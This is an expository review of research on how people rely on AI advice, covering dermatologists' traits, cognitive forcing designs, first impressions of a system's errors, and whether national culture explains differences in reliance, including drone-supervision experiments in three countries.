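Two doctors with equal skill and the same training in AI may still treat its advice differently if one enjoys working through hard cases more or is quicker to trust machines. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, measured four such differences among dermatologists.

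| Difference | Meaning | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Need for cognition | How much a person enjoys effortful thinking | Ratings of six statements, such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems" |
| Disposition to trust | A general tendency to trust technology, whatever the system | Ratings of six statements, such as "Technology is reliable" |
| Trust in the situation at hand | Trust in the particular system in use | Ratings of five statements, such as "I believe in the system" |
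| Self-confidence | The belief that one's own decision is the best possible | How close the first answer lies to either end of a scale from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant" |

Need for cognition and disposition to trust are traits, which stay much the same across situations, so an employer could measure them before hiring. Trust in a particular system and confidence in a particular decision arise only on the job.

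### Dermatologists who kept their own answers

The 223 dermatologists averaged 15.5 years in the field, and most came from the mailing list of the German professional association. Each judged 24 images of skin lesions on a scale from 0 (benign) to 100 (malignant), saw an AI system's estimate and could then change the answer. They knew the AI was right about 80 per cent of the time, and it was wrong on five of the 24 images. Answers near the middle of the scale counted as wrong.

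The AI's advice raised the dermatologists' accuracy only from 64 to 65 per cent, although always following it would have raised it to 79 per cent. The dermatologists kept 487 of the 569 right answers that the AI contradicted (a relative self-reliance of 86 per cent). But they accepted only 139 of its 1,384 useful corrections (a relative AI reliance of 10 per cent).

Dermatologists with more years of experience trusted the AI less and relied on themselves more. The part of this effect explained by trust was small. Each extra year lowered relative AI reliance by about 0.1 percentage points and raised relative self-reliance by about as much, so 30 years would make a difference of about 3 points. Years of experience did not predict accuracy on this task, so senior dermatologists relied on themselves more without being more accurate.

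Disposition to trust also affected reliance through trust in the specific AI. Dermatologists who generally trusted technology trusted this AI more, and those who trusted it more followed it more, whether it was right or wrong. Each extra point on the five-point disposition scale was associated with 2.5 percentage points more relative AI reliance and 3.0 points less relative self-reliance. However, the dermatologists rated their trust after the task, so some may have reported more trust because they had followed the AI often.

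Judging by the test statistics in Küper and colleagues' paper, trust in the system explained about 6 per cent of the variance in relative AI reliance and about 4 per cent in relative self-reliance. The paper reports 24.1 and 21 per cent, but those figures match the correlations (0.24 and 0.21), which have to be squared to give a share of variance.

Need for cognition affected neither trust nor reliance. Küper and colleagues suggest this was because the AI gave only a verdict, so people who enjoy thinking had no reasoning to examine.

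### Making people think before they see the advice

They had expected an effect partly because of an older experiment, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). It started from the theory that people make most decisions quickly and by habit, and think slowly and deliberately only when something prompts them to. A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts the quick judgement. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs do this.

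The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 per cent of cases. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing them.

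When the AI was wrong, people followed its suggestion 64 per cent of the time if they saw it at once, compared with 48 per cent across the three forcing designs (d = 0.36, a small to moderate effect). Those who saw it at once picked the right ingredient 8 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent with forcing and 49 per cent for people who answered the same questions without AI. Forcing therefore recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

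Forcing did not improve overall accuracy, which was 56 per cent without it and 57 per cent with it. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so these averages imply that accuracy on the rest fell from about 72 to 67 per cent. Forcing seems to have led people to reject more good advice as well as more bad. Guo and colleagues found a similar trade-off in the re-arrest experiment when people answered first.

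Buçinca and colleagues also split the participants at the median score for need for cognition and concluded that forcing helped the high scorers more. The table shows what each half did when the AI was wrong. (The percentages are adjusted averages, so the rows do not add up to exactly 100.)

| Need for cognition and design | Followed the AI | Made a different error | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, advice at once | 77% | 16% | 8% |
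| High, with forcing | 57% | 15% | 29% |
| Low, advice at once | 50% | 38% | 9% |
| Low, with forcing | 37% | 39% | 26% |

Over-reliance fell by 20 percentage points among high scorers (d = 0.50) and by 13 points among low scorers (d = 0.27). Only the first fall was statistically significant, but the 7-point gap between them could easily be chance, because each underlying percentage has a standard error of 5 or 6 points. Right answers rose by almost as much among low scorers (17 points) as among high scorers (21 points). A stricter measure, which also required the best replacement, gives more support to the claim of unequal benefit, because only high scorers improved significantly on it, from 2 to 11 per cent.

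The high scorers followed wrong advice more often in both designs, which is the opposite of what one would expect from people who like to think. But when the advice was wrong, they chose the right answer about as often as the low scorers. There were about ten ingredients to choose from, so a low scorer who ignored the AI often picked another wrong one, and a count of over-reliance leaves out such errors. High scorers also did better on the task overall (67 per cent compared with 44), so the comparison does not control for skill.

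Later experiments suggest that answering before seeing the AI's advice protects experts less. The dermatologists all answered first, but when the AI contradicted a right answer, they still gave it up 14 per cent of the time. Reading the mammogram first also did little to protect the breast radiologists in Pesapane and colleagues' study from altered recommendations.

*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to language models. In the experiment, 21 people built investment portfolios with two AI assistants. One recommended funds, and the other asked users to write down their reasoning and then commented on it. The second led to slightly better decisions, but the first took less mental effort, and participants were evenly split on which they preferred. Their personality, expertise and way of making decisions influenced their preference, but the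 sample was too small to show which assistant would benefit whom.

### Who defers to a chatbot

The largest recent evidence on how individuals differ in their use of language models comes from Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes three experiments with more than 1,300 participants and nearly 10,000 trials. Participants chose to consult a chatbot on more than half of the trials. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, they answered correctly about 46 per cent of the time without the chatbot, 71 per cent when it was right and 31 per cent when it was wrong.

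Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender. People surrendered more if they trusted AI more, or had a lower need for cognition or lower fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). A higher need for cognition was therefore associated with more over-reliance in the meal experiment, less over-reliance with the chatbot, and neither more nor less among dermatologists.

One possible reason is that need for cognition matters most when thinking harder is enough to expose the error. A person can often check the answer to a reasoning problem by working it through, but cannot learn to recognise a melanoma through effort alone. People who enjoy thinking may also be better at reasoning problems, in which case skill explains part of the apparent effect of thinking style.

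The large headline effect size (Cohen's h = 0.81) compares people's accuracy when the chatbot was right with their accuracy when it was wrong. It measures how much the chatbot's answers affected accuracy, not how well a personality questionnaire predicts who will defer.

### First impressions of an AI system

People also differ in what they happen to have seen a system do. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) showed 111 people 40 images of insects and similar animals, each with a label supposedly from an AI. Only 19 labels were right. About half the participants saw all the right labels first, and the others saw all the wrong ones first. Roughly half of all participants had studied entomology for at least a year, and the rest knew little or nothing about it.

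The order changed trust only among people who knew entomology. Those who saw the right labels first began with high trust and lowered it as the errors appeared. Those who saw the wrong labels first began with low trust and mostly kept it, although every label from the middle of the session onwards was right. One noticed the improvement but wrote that "by then I distrusted the system's [outputs]". The novices trusted the AI in either order and overestimated its accuracy. The interaction between knowledge and order was large, with a partial η² of about 0.20. (Partial η² is the share of variation that an effect explains once the other effects have been set aside.)

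Novices could not see most of the errors, so the timing of the errors hardly mattered. The experiment measured trust and perceived accuracy, but participants made no decisions with the AI's help, so it does not show that first impressions change experts' reliance.

A second experiment came closer to measuring reliance, but only among novices. In *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions* (2022), Nourani, Roy and colleagues asked 110 students to check whether kitchen staff were following a set of rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. The students searched 30 cooking videos with an AI that recognised some foods and actions well and others badly. Those who began with rules that showed the AI's strengths made more errors over the whole task than those who began with rules that showed its weaknesses (partial η² = 0.058). The students who saw the weaknesses first,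 however, underestimated how well the AI recognised the things it was good at (partial η² = 0.056). Explaining the AI's results did not remove either effect.

These novices were sensitive to order, unlike the novices who looked at insects, probably because anyone can see whether a video shows a carrot. If so, a first impression depends on being able to notice errors, and expertise in the field matters only when noticing them requires it.

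The effect on decisions may be smaller still. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 713 people in total. Participants saw blurred photographs in which a supposed AI had drawn a box around a face, and had six seconds to confirm or move the box. In the first experiment, the AI's accuracy rose from 40 to 80 per cent halfway through, fell from 80 to 40, or stayed at 60.

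On difficult images where the AI's box was wrong, participants' boxes overlapped the AI's by an average of 19 per cent if they had seen more errors early, and by 24 per cent in the other two groups. A perfect answer would have overlapped by about 12 per cent, because some of the wrong boxes covered part of the face. The order of errors made almost no difference on easy images, and did not affect how much participants said they trusted the AI. In the second experiment, participants believed that the AI had been updated between two sessions. Its accuracy in the first session had no effect on how much they agreed with it in the second, so people may set aside an old impression if they believe the system has changed.

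### Whether confident people are safer

A person who is sure of an answer is less likely to give it up, which helps if the answer is right. The dermatologists' results give this idea some support. Those who were more confident in their first answers were more accurate and more often kept correct answers when the advice was wrong. They did not accept significantly fewer useful corrections.

Part of the link between confidence and self-reliance may come from how Küper and colleagues measured both. They inferred confidence from how close an answer was to either end of the scale, and a correct answer near either end must move further before it counts as wrong. Suppose two dermatologists correctly judge a lesion benign, one at 10 and the other at 38, and the AI wrongly says 80. If both move a tenth of the way towards the advice, the first ends at 17, which is still right, and the second ends at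 42, which is wrong because the cutoff is 40. The first would appear more self-reliant, although both gave the advice equal weight.

Confidence can also make people reject good advice. Nourani, Roy and colleagues describe experiments by Sieck and Arkes in which people predicted jurors' opinions with help from a statistical model. Participants generally preferred their gut feeling, even when told that the model was right 77 per cent of the time. The dermatologists gave up 82 right answers after wrong advice but kept 1,245 wrong answers despite right advice, so making them more confident would have addressed the smaller problem.

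Confidence is useful when people have it on the cases where they are more accurate than the AI. If a doctor keeps their own answer when confident and otherwise follows an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time on every kind of case, the doctor will outperform the AI only if more than 80 per cent of those confident answers are right.

| Per 100 cases | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases on which the doctor is confident | 50 | 80 |
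| Right when confident | 90% | 70% |
| Right answers from confident cases | 45 | 56 |
| Right answers from following the AI on the rest | 40 | 16 |
| Total right | 85 | 72 |

Doctor B is confident more often and does worse than the AI alone. A doctor gains from this rule only if she is more accurate than the AI on the cases where she is confident. Her confidence after seeing the advice is also an unreliable guide, because the chatbot in Shaw and Nave's experiments made people more confident even when they had followed its wrong advice.

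### Selecting or training staff by their traits

A stable trait would be useful for choosing staff if it predicted reliance strongly and in the same direction across tasks. Disposition to trust comes closest. More trusting people relied more on AI in dermatology and in an earlier experiment by Küper and Krämer, in which lay people assigned paintings to art periods. Liking technology and feeling in control of it also predicted reliance in the painting task, but not among the dermatologists, who had their own expertise to draw on.

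The effects are too small to be useful for selecting staff. Even trust in the system itself, which people can report only after using it, correlated at only 0.24 with relative AI reliance. If a clinic chose the more trusting half of a group of dermatologists, a correlation of that size would put about 58 per cent of them in the upper half for accepting useful corrections, compared with 50 per cent if it chose at random.

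Dermatologists more disposed to trust would also give up more right answers. Across the experiment's 5,352 decisions, one extra point of disposition to trust would have led to about 35 more useful corrections and about 17 more right answers being abandoned, a net gain of a third of a percentage point in accuracy. With a less accurate AI, the same trait could lower accuracy.

The experiment measured each person's reliance crudely. On average, a dermatologist had only six chances to accept a useful correction and fewer than three to keep a right answer against wrong advice. The true correlation may therefore be higher than the measured one. But with so few cases, nobody has yet shown a strong correlation, and a clinic cannot select people on one that might not exist.

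The case for training people according to their traits is no stronger. Buçinca and colleagues propose stricter forcing for people with a low need for cognition, although their low scorers gained almost as many right answers from the ordinary kind. Küper and colleagues recommend helping less experienced, trusting doctors spot the AI's errors and encouraging experienced ones to reconsider their first answers. Both seem sensible, but the direct test that Yu and colleagues recommend for radiologists would better show who needs which, if it used many more than 24 images.

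## What "culture" means in studies of reliance

When people in two countries use AI differently, researchers often attribute the difference to national culture, meaning the values and norms that people in a country widely share. They usually measure it by averaging survey answers. The weak effects of personal traits among the dermatologists don't rule out an effect of culture, because a norm can influence everyone in a country at once. But a national average doesn't show how an individual doctor responds to a particular piece of advice, so researchers need to test whether and how culture affects that decision.

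### Hofstede's dimensions

The most widely used measures of culture come from the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, who in 1980 published an analysis of surveys of IBM employees around the world. He averaged the answers to each question by country, looked for questions whose averages rose and fell together, and combined them into scores that mostly run from 0 to 100. Three of his dimensions appear most often in research on automated advice.

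| Dimension | What a high score means | Usual prediction about advice |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | Less powerful people accept that power is unequal | People treat the system as an authority and question it less |
| Individualism | People look after themselves and their close family rather than a wider group | People guard their independence and discount advice |
| Uncertainty avoidance | People feel threatened by unclear or unpredictable situations | People lose trust in a system that errs unpredictably |

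The prediction from power distance assumes that a junior who has learned not to question seniors will also defer to a computer, but she will do so only if she ranks it above herself. In surveys reported by Helmreich, Wilhelm and colleagues in *Culture, Error, and Crew Resource Management*, pilots from countries with high power distance were more positive about automation and more inclined to use it in all circumstances, perhaps because they saw the computer as a high-status crew member. But a senior surgeon in such a country might just as well see the software as a subordinate and overrule it freely.

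The prediction from individualism comes from research on human advisers. In *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*, Schultze and Chen (2025) reason that people in collectivist countries are less likely to see advice as a threat to their autonomy, and may feel pressure to follow it to stay on good terms with the adviser. People have no such relationship to protect with software, so only the first reason applies to AI.

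Predictions also conflict when researchers combine theories. *The Effect of Culture on Trust in Automation*, by Chien, Lewis and colleagues, compares the United States, Taiwan and Turkey, whose power distance scores are 40, 58 and 66. It also uses a second theory, which divides cultures by the source of a person's worth. In "dignity" cultures (the United States), worth comes from within. In "face" cultures (Taiwan), it comes from a person's standing in a stable hierarchy. In "honour" cultures (Turkey), it comes from both, so people must defend it.

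Chien and colleagues write that high power distance should make people quick to trust automation, yet of the three countries they compare, they expect the highest initial trust in the United States, where power distance is lowest. They write that people in collectivist countries with high power distance should be slow to trust again after a failure, but their formal hypothesis is that the Taiwanese will regain trust fastest. They also expect the Taiwanese to keep relying on faulty automation because of high power distance, although Turkey scores higher on that measure. These predictions are so flexible that most differences among the three countries would fit one of them.

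### Tight norms and models of the self

Cultural tightness is how strong a society's norms are and how little it tolerates people who break them. *Reliance on AI in Augmented Strategic Decision-Making* (2026) links tightness to greater reliance on AI among 172 managers in seven countries, who responded to written scenarios. Government endorsement of AI strengthened this reliance in tighter cultures.

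The reasoning is that people in tight cultures do what others expect of them, so they follow AI advice if using AI is expected. By the same logic, tightness should reduce reliance in a hospital where colleagues expect a doctor to reach her own diagnosis. A researcher therefore has to know both a culture's tightness and the local norm about AI to predict reliance.

Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, begin with how people understand themselves. People with an independent model of the self see themselves as separate from their environment and try to change it to suit their own goals, while people with an interdependent model see themselves as part of it and adjust to it. Since AI is part of the environment, people with an independent model should want to control it, while people with an interdependent model should want to connect with it and be more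 willing to let it influence them.

Ge and colleagues surveyed 348 people about their ideal AI. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how important control and connection were, and chose between an AI with autonomy and one with little autonomy.

| | Control | Connection | Preferred an AI with autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Americans | 4.21 | 2.61 | 28% |
| African Americans | 4.08 | 3.13 | 48% |
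| Chinese | 3.72 | 3.81 | 76% |

The differences fit the theory, and most of them remained after adjustment for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI. However, the questions concerned an imagined future AI, and Ge and colleagues say they do not know whether such preferences predict how people deal with real systems. A person may want an AI with autonomy and still doubt its reading of an X-ray, so the results do not establish that Chinese users would follow AI advice more readily.

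### From values to reliance, link by link

Most cultural explanations of reliance depend on the same argument:

1. People in different countries hold different values.
2. A person's values affect how far they trust an AI system.
3. Trust affects reliance.
4. So people in different countries rely on AI to different degrees because of their values.

The first premise is true of averages, but most of the variation lies within countries. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, combined 558 studies that used Hofstede's framework and found that only 16 to 21 per cent of the variation in values lay between countries. Even that range overstates how well nationality predicts a person's values, because each data point was a sample average, which hides differences among the people sampled. For individual survey answers, Taras and colleagues cite Hofstede's figure of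 4.2 per cent.

A comparison of two countries shows what 4.2 per cent means. One is a standard deviation above the average country on some value, and the other is a standard deviation below. If answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the first country will outscore a randomly chosen person from the second about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

Brewer and Venaik (2014), in *The Ecological Fallacy in National Culture Research*, use Hofstede's own data to show another problem with giving each person their country's score. Hofstede built power distance from three questions: whether employees are afraid to disagree with their managers, how autocratic they find their manager, and what kind of manager they would prefer. Across 53 countries, the average answers to any two of these questions had a correlation of about 0.5 in absolute value, but across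 individuals the correlation was about 0.05. A nurse who says her colleagues fear their manager is therefore hardly more likely than anyone else to prefer an autocratic one. The answers vary together across countries, but they don't measure a trait that an individual nurse could have more or less of.

Two variables can also be correlated across group averages but not among the individuals within each group. Brewer and Venaik cite an example constructed by the psychologist Thorndike in which intelligence and crowded housing have a correlation of 0.9 across the averages of 12 city districts and none within any district. Similarly, countries with higher power distance could show more reliance on AI even if, within each country, the most deferential people relied on it no more than anyone else.

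Testing the second premise means comparing answers to trust questionnaires, which requires measurement equivalence, the condition that a question or task measures the same thing in every group compared. A simple model of a person's answer shows what this involves:

answer = τ + λ × trust + error

Here λ is how much the answer rises with each unit of actual trust, and τ is the expected answer when trust is zero. Comparing national averages requires both to be the same in every country.

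Response styles can break this condition. Suppose nurses in two countries have the same actual trust, 3 on a five-point scale, and λ is 1 in both. If nurses in one country tend to agree with any statement, their τ might be 0.5 instead of 0, so their average would be 3.5 and the gap would reflect only how people fill in forms. Some people favour the ends of a scale and others the middle, which changes λ as well.

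Translation can cause a similar problem. In *From OECD to India*, Agrawal, Kandul and colleagues (2023) measured trust in an adviser's capacity separately from trust in its morality. Participants from OECD countries, mostly in Europe and North America, rated AI above human experts on capacity and below them on morality. If the word for "trust" suggests competence in one language and honesty in another, the translation alone could make one country look more trusting of AI.

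Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2015) addressed this in *Cross-Country Validation of a Cultural Scale in Measuring Trust in Automation* by developing a questionnaire with American, German, Taiwanese and Turkish samples. They report that it measured trust reliably across all four. This is better than translating a scale tested only on Americans, but a questionnaire can be reliable in every country and still have a different τ in each.

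The third premise is weak, because trust is often a poor guide to reliance.

Even if all three premises hold, the effect shrinks at each link. Country accounts for 4.2 per cent of the variation in answers about values, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2. A fairly generous assumption for the correlation between values and trust is 0.3, and the dermatologists' correlation between trust and reliance was 0.24. If culture works only through this chain, the correlation between country and reliance is the product of the three, about 0.015. If individuals' rates of following advice have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, two countries a standard deviation above and below the average country would then differ by less than half a point. Imprecise questionnaires make each correlation look smaller than it is, but correcting for that would not raise the difference to ten points.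 If an experiment finds a large gap between countries, something other than this chain probably produced most of it.

### What travels with nationality

Many other things differ between countries, and each can change reliance without any difference in values.

| Difference | How it could change reliance |
|---|---|
| Language | Staff who read the advice in a second language take longer to check it |
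| Wealth | A poor hospital may have no specialist whom staff could ask instead |
| Staffing | Fewer staff have less time to check each case |
| Earlier exposure to AI | Staff who have seen a system fail may discount the next one |
| Law and liability | A doctor who risks a lawsuit for overriding the AI has a reason to follow it |
| Quality of the local system | A system developed on another country's patients may err more, so staff are right to reject more of its advice |

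Wealth is especially hard to separate from values. Taras and colleagues found that richer people and richer societies are more individualistic, and Enomoto and Geisler (2017) note a strong negative correlation between individualism and power distance. They also describe a 1993 Boeing study that found more airline accidents in countries with high power distance. Deference in the cockpit might explain this, but so might older aircraft and worse-equipped airports in poorer countries.

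Samples from different countries can also differ in ways other than culture. Agrawal and colleagues recruited their OECD participants on one online platform and their Indian participants on another. The OECD group was younger (25 on average, compared with 35), with a larger share of women (58 per cent, compared with 24) and a smaller share of people who had studied mathematics (36 per cent, compared with 81). Adjusting for such differences helps, but researchers can adjust only for those they recorded. Chien, Lewis and Sycara, in *Influence of Culture, Transparency, Trust, and Degree of Automation on Automation Use*, concede that their student samples from three countries may differ in computer skills and experience with automation.

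The task itself can favour one country. Schultze and Chen criticise an earlier comparison of advice-taking in France and Japan because participants had to say when the Empire State Building was finished and when Marilyn Monroe died. The Japanese students' first answers were much less accurate than the French students'. The Japanese students also took more advice, but people take more advice on hard questions, so the difference could reflect what they had learned at school rather than collectivism. Schultze and Chen instead designed a task in which participants estimate rainfall from measurements the experimenter supplies, so local knowledge doesn't help.

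### Two hospitals whose doctors share the same values

Suppose two hospitals in different countries use the same AI to read chest X-rays. Their doctors are equally skilled, hold the same values and follow the same rule, which is to check the AI's advice when they have time and accept it when they don't. When they check, they follow 90 per cent of the correct advice and 30 per cent of the wrong advice.

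Hospital A is short of staff, so its doctors can check only 30 per cent of cases. Hospital B's doctors can check 80 per cent. The developer trained the AI on patients like those at Hospital A, where it is right 90 per cent of the time. At Hospital B, which has different scanners, it is right 70 per cent of the time.

| Per 1,000 cases | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted without checking | 700 | 200 |
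| Right advice followed after checking | 243 of 270 | 504 of 560 |
| Wrong advice followed after checking | 9 of 30 | 72 of 240 |
| All advice followed | 952 (95%) | 776 (78%) |
| Wrong advice followed, with or without checking | 79 of 100 (79%) | 132 of 300 (44%) |

Staffing accounts for the whole gap in over-reliance between the two hospitals and about 14 points of the 18-point gap in overall reliance. The quality of the AI accounts for the rest. If Hospital B's doctors could check only 30 per cent of cases, they would follow 79 per cent of the wrong advice, as Hospital A's doctors do, and 92 per cent of all advice. But a researcher who knew only the last two rows would see much more over-reliance at Hospital A, and if its country also had a higher power distance score, deference to authority would look like a good explanation.

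### Pilots and professional culture

Studying airline pilots partly avoids these problems, because pilots do similar work with similar training and equipment wherever they live. In 2000 the psychologist Ashleigh Merritt published a study of whether Hofstede's dimensions would reappear among 9,400 male airline pilots in 19 countries. They did, and more clearly when Merritt dropped the requirement to use Hofstede's questions and formulas. Without it, the pilots' national scores correlated with Hofstede's at 0.96 for individualism, 0.87 for power distance, 0.75 for masculinity (valuing achievement and competition over care and quality of life) and 0.68 for uncertainty avoidance.

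National differences in attitude therefore persist among people who share a profession. The need for different questions also shows why measurement equivalence matters, since a question that measures uncertainty avoidance in an office may not measure it in a cockpit. Helmreich, Merritt and colleagues could reproduce that dimension only by redefining it as a belief in written procedures and unbreakable rules. However, a high correlation is easier to obtain when researchers can choose the questions, especially with only 19 countries.

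Merritt concluded that national culture influences behaviour in the cockpit beyond the effect of pilots' professional culture. But the data were survey answers, which support a claim about attitudes. Those attitudes may not predict behaviour, just as trust often fails to predict reliance.

Professional culture means the norms that members of an occupation share, often across countries. In a study of more than 15,000 pilots, Helmreich and colleagues found that pilots in over 20 countries had much the same pride in the job and the same unrealistic belief that fatigue does not affect them. They found equally unrealistic attitudes among doctors and ships' crews. People who think tiredness never impairs their judgment have less reason to accept a correction from software when they are tired, so this belief could lead to under-reliance in any country.

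Occupation may shape some values more than nationality does. In Taras and colleagues' data, seven occupational groups accounted for about half of the variation in power distance, far more than 32 countries did. But the groups were categories such as worker, clerk, top manager and student, so the result partly reflects rank and is little evidence of whether surgeons differ from pilots.

Culture also differs between employers. At one airline that Helmreich and colleagues surveyed, 68 per cent of pilots believed management would act on their safety suggestions, compared with 19 per cent at another. A study that compares one hospital per country can't separate differences between employers from differences between countries.

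### Nationality as an explanation

The best argument for taking nationality seriously is that culture can affect what people do whatever their own values are. *What national culture dimension scores for individuals tell us about people* calculated scores for 44,000 people in 54 countries and found a large overlap between countries, but still defends national culture as a "codebook" that everyone in a country uses. A junior doctor who privately rejects hierarchy may still know that contradicting the approved system will look insolent. Because this kind of influence doesn't depend on personal values, the small effect calculated above would not limit it.

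Schools, courts and media also tend to follow national borders, which gives people in a country some common experience. An earlier meta-analysis, *Examining the impact of Culture's Consequences* (Taras, Kirkman and Steel, 2010), found that cultural values predict outcomes better in culturally tighter countries, as one would expect if shared norms matter.

Critics reply that nationality covers everything that differs between two places, not just culture. McSweeney (2013), in *Fashion founded on a flaw*, entirely rejects the idea that national culture determines behaviour within countries. That claim is too strong given the pilot surveys, but the objection does apply to any study that finds a difference between countries and then uses a Hofstede score to explain it.

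Nationality is useful for describing where reliance differs. A company that sells the same diagnostic software in ten countries should test it in all ten, whatever causes the differences. To show that culture is the cause, researchers would have to give people the same cases, advice and time, measure their values or norms, and find that the gap between countries shrinks after accounting for those values or norms. They would also need many countries, because with only two, any difference between them could explain the result equally well.

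## Whether people in different countries act on AI advice differently

The best evidence comes from experiments in which people in several countries made decisions about the same cases after receiving the same advice. The participants were students or members of the public, not professionals. The results are therefore evidence of how people from different countries handle advice on an unfamiliar task, but only indirect evidence of whether a Turkish radiologist would use the same software differently from an American one.

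### A target finder in three countries

Chien and colleagues recruited 120 students from three universities, one each in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey. Each student supervised five simulated military drones, steering them away from danger and deciding whether to attack suspected targets. An automatic target finder drew a box around each suspected target. A red border meant a target was likely, and a yellow border meant the detection was less certain. A green border, without a box, meant there was probably no target. Before deciding, students could wait three seconds for a sharper image. After each decision, they learned whether it was right.

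The target finder was right 80 per cent of the time for half of the students. For the other half, its yellow warnings were right only 20 per cent of the time, which lowered its overall accuracy to 60 per cent.

| | United States | Taiwan | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in automation before the task (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 3.48 | 3.26 |
| Decisions in which students checked the sharper image | 48% | 51% | 42% |
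| Right decisions, all students | 82% | 80% | 76% |
| Right decisions, students with the 80 per cent finder | 84% | 81% | 78% |

The three groups differed in trust, but they agreed with the red and yellow alerts about equally often. Country accounted for 0.3 per cent of the variation in agreement once the other effects were set aside (partial η² = 0.003), and the small differences between countries could easily be due to chance. The target finder's reliability accounted for 77 per cent, with students in all three countries agreeing much less often with the less reliable finder.

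The groups did differ in which alarms they accepted. Turkish students agreed with fewer correct alarms than the other two groups, and with more false alarms than the Americans. These differences were small: country accounted for 4.6 per cent of the variation in agreement with correct alarms and 1.7 per cent with false ones. The Turkish students' level of reliance was the same as the other groups', so in Guo and colleagues' terms they lost points through poor discrimination between correct and false alarms.

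The best level of reliance differed between groups. Had they always followed the 80 per cent finder, the Turkish students would have been 2 points more accurate and the Americans 4 points less accurate. This may explain an odd result from the busier sessions, in which the drones flew twice as fast and students agreed with more alerts. Accuracy rose by 4 points among the Taiwanese and Turkish students but fell by 2 among the Americans. Chien and colleagues suggest the extra agreement helped the first two groups because the finder was about as accurate as they were, or more so.

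The Turkish students trusted the target finder least and also checked its output least, even though distrust would be expected to lead to more checking. Some earlier researchers had treated a lack of checking as a sign of trust, which would have made the Turkish students look like the most trusting group.

### After the first error

Over-reliance differed most clearly in decisions after the target finder's first error. Turkish students followed wrong advice in 45 per cent of these decisions, compared with 33 per cent for the Americans and 34 per cent for the Taiwanese.

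These percentages are shares of all decisions, including those in which the advice was right. The share of wrong advice that students followed can be calculated from the other published figures. Turkish students followed the finder in 62 per cent of decisions and the advice was wrong in 45 of those 62, so they followed right advice in 17 per cent. They made the right decision in 39 per cent, so they must have rejected wrong advice in the other 22 per cent. The advice was therefore wrong in 67 per cent of decisions (45 + 22), and the students followed about two-thirds of that wrong advice.

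| After the first error | United States | Taiwan | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the finder, right or wrong | 56% | 65% | 62% |
| Followed wrong advice, share of all decisions | 33% | 34% | 45% |
| Followed wrong advice, share of wrong advice (recalculated) | 52% | 59% | 67% |

The Turkish students still rank highest, but the Taiwanese students are now about halfway between the Turkish and American students instead of level with the Americans. The figures also imply that the finder was wrong in about six of every ten of these decisions, much more often than in the experiment as a whole, so these decisions may be a poor guide to how people behave after an error in ordinary use.

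Chien and colleagues consider their prediction about Taiwanese students and faulty automation partly confirmed, but the differences in the first row of the table could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

The tests also make small differences between countries look more certain than they are. Each student completed two ten-minute sessions, for 720 sessions in total. The main analyses have 672 degrees of freedom, which is 720 minus the 48 combinations of conditions, and this implies that the researchers treated the sessions as independent. Two sessions by the same person usually resemble each other, so they provide less information about a country than sessions by two different people.

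### The same students and a route planner

Chien, Lewis and colleagues separately analysed the students' other task, which was to keep the drones from colliding with one another or entering hazardous areas. Some students had a planner that offered a new route whenever the system predicted a collision. They could press a button to accept the route without seeing it first, steer by hand, or do nothing. For half of the students with a planner, the map also marked where the collision would happen. Each condition had 30 students per country.

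When the map did not mark the collision, American and Turkish students accepted an average of 5.5 routes, and Taiwanese students accepted 11.3. When the map marked it, acceptance rose to about 13 routes, and to 14.7 among Taiwanese students. The share of offered routes that students accepted ranged from 22 per cent among Turkish students without the marking to 79 per cent among Taiwanese students with it.

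Acceptance differed reliably between countries only when students could not see the reason for the new route. In that condition, country accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation in acceptance, judging by the published test statistics. This was the largest national difference in overall reliance in any of these experiments.

Chien and colleagues describe the Taiwanese students' behaviour as automation bias, because they accepted advice without understanding its basis and trusted the planner no more than the Americans did. However, the collision warnings were right 90 per cent of the time, and the planner's routes always avoided the danger. The researchers themselves say that a student who accepted every route would have had no collisions between drones and only a few unnecessary detours. The Taiwanese came closest to this policy, so the larger failing was under-reliance by the other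 two groups. Accepting unexplained routes so readily could become a problem with a less reliable planner, but the experiment did not include one.

The American students steered by hand more often than the Taiwanese students did, so some of those who rejected the planner's route were steering their own instead of neglecting the drone.

Chien and colleagues also conclude that trust influenced acceptance strongly in Turkey (a correlation of 0.44), moderately in the United States (0.27) and not at all in Taiwan (0.17). Each correlation is based on only 60 sessions from 30 students, so even the gap between Turkey and Taiwan could be chance, and the experiment does not establish that trust matters more in one country than in another.

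### Differences in skill before any advice

Another group of students steered the drones without collision warnings or a planner. In this group too, the Turkish students' drones spent more time dangerously close to one another than the other students' drones did. The Turkish students also used computers less, averaging 18 hours a week, compared with 25 for the Americans and 31 for the Taiwanese.

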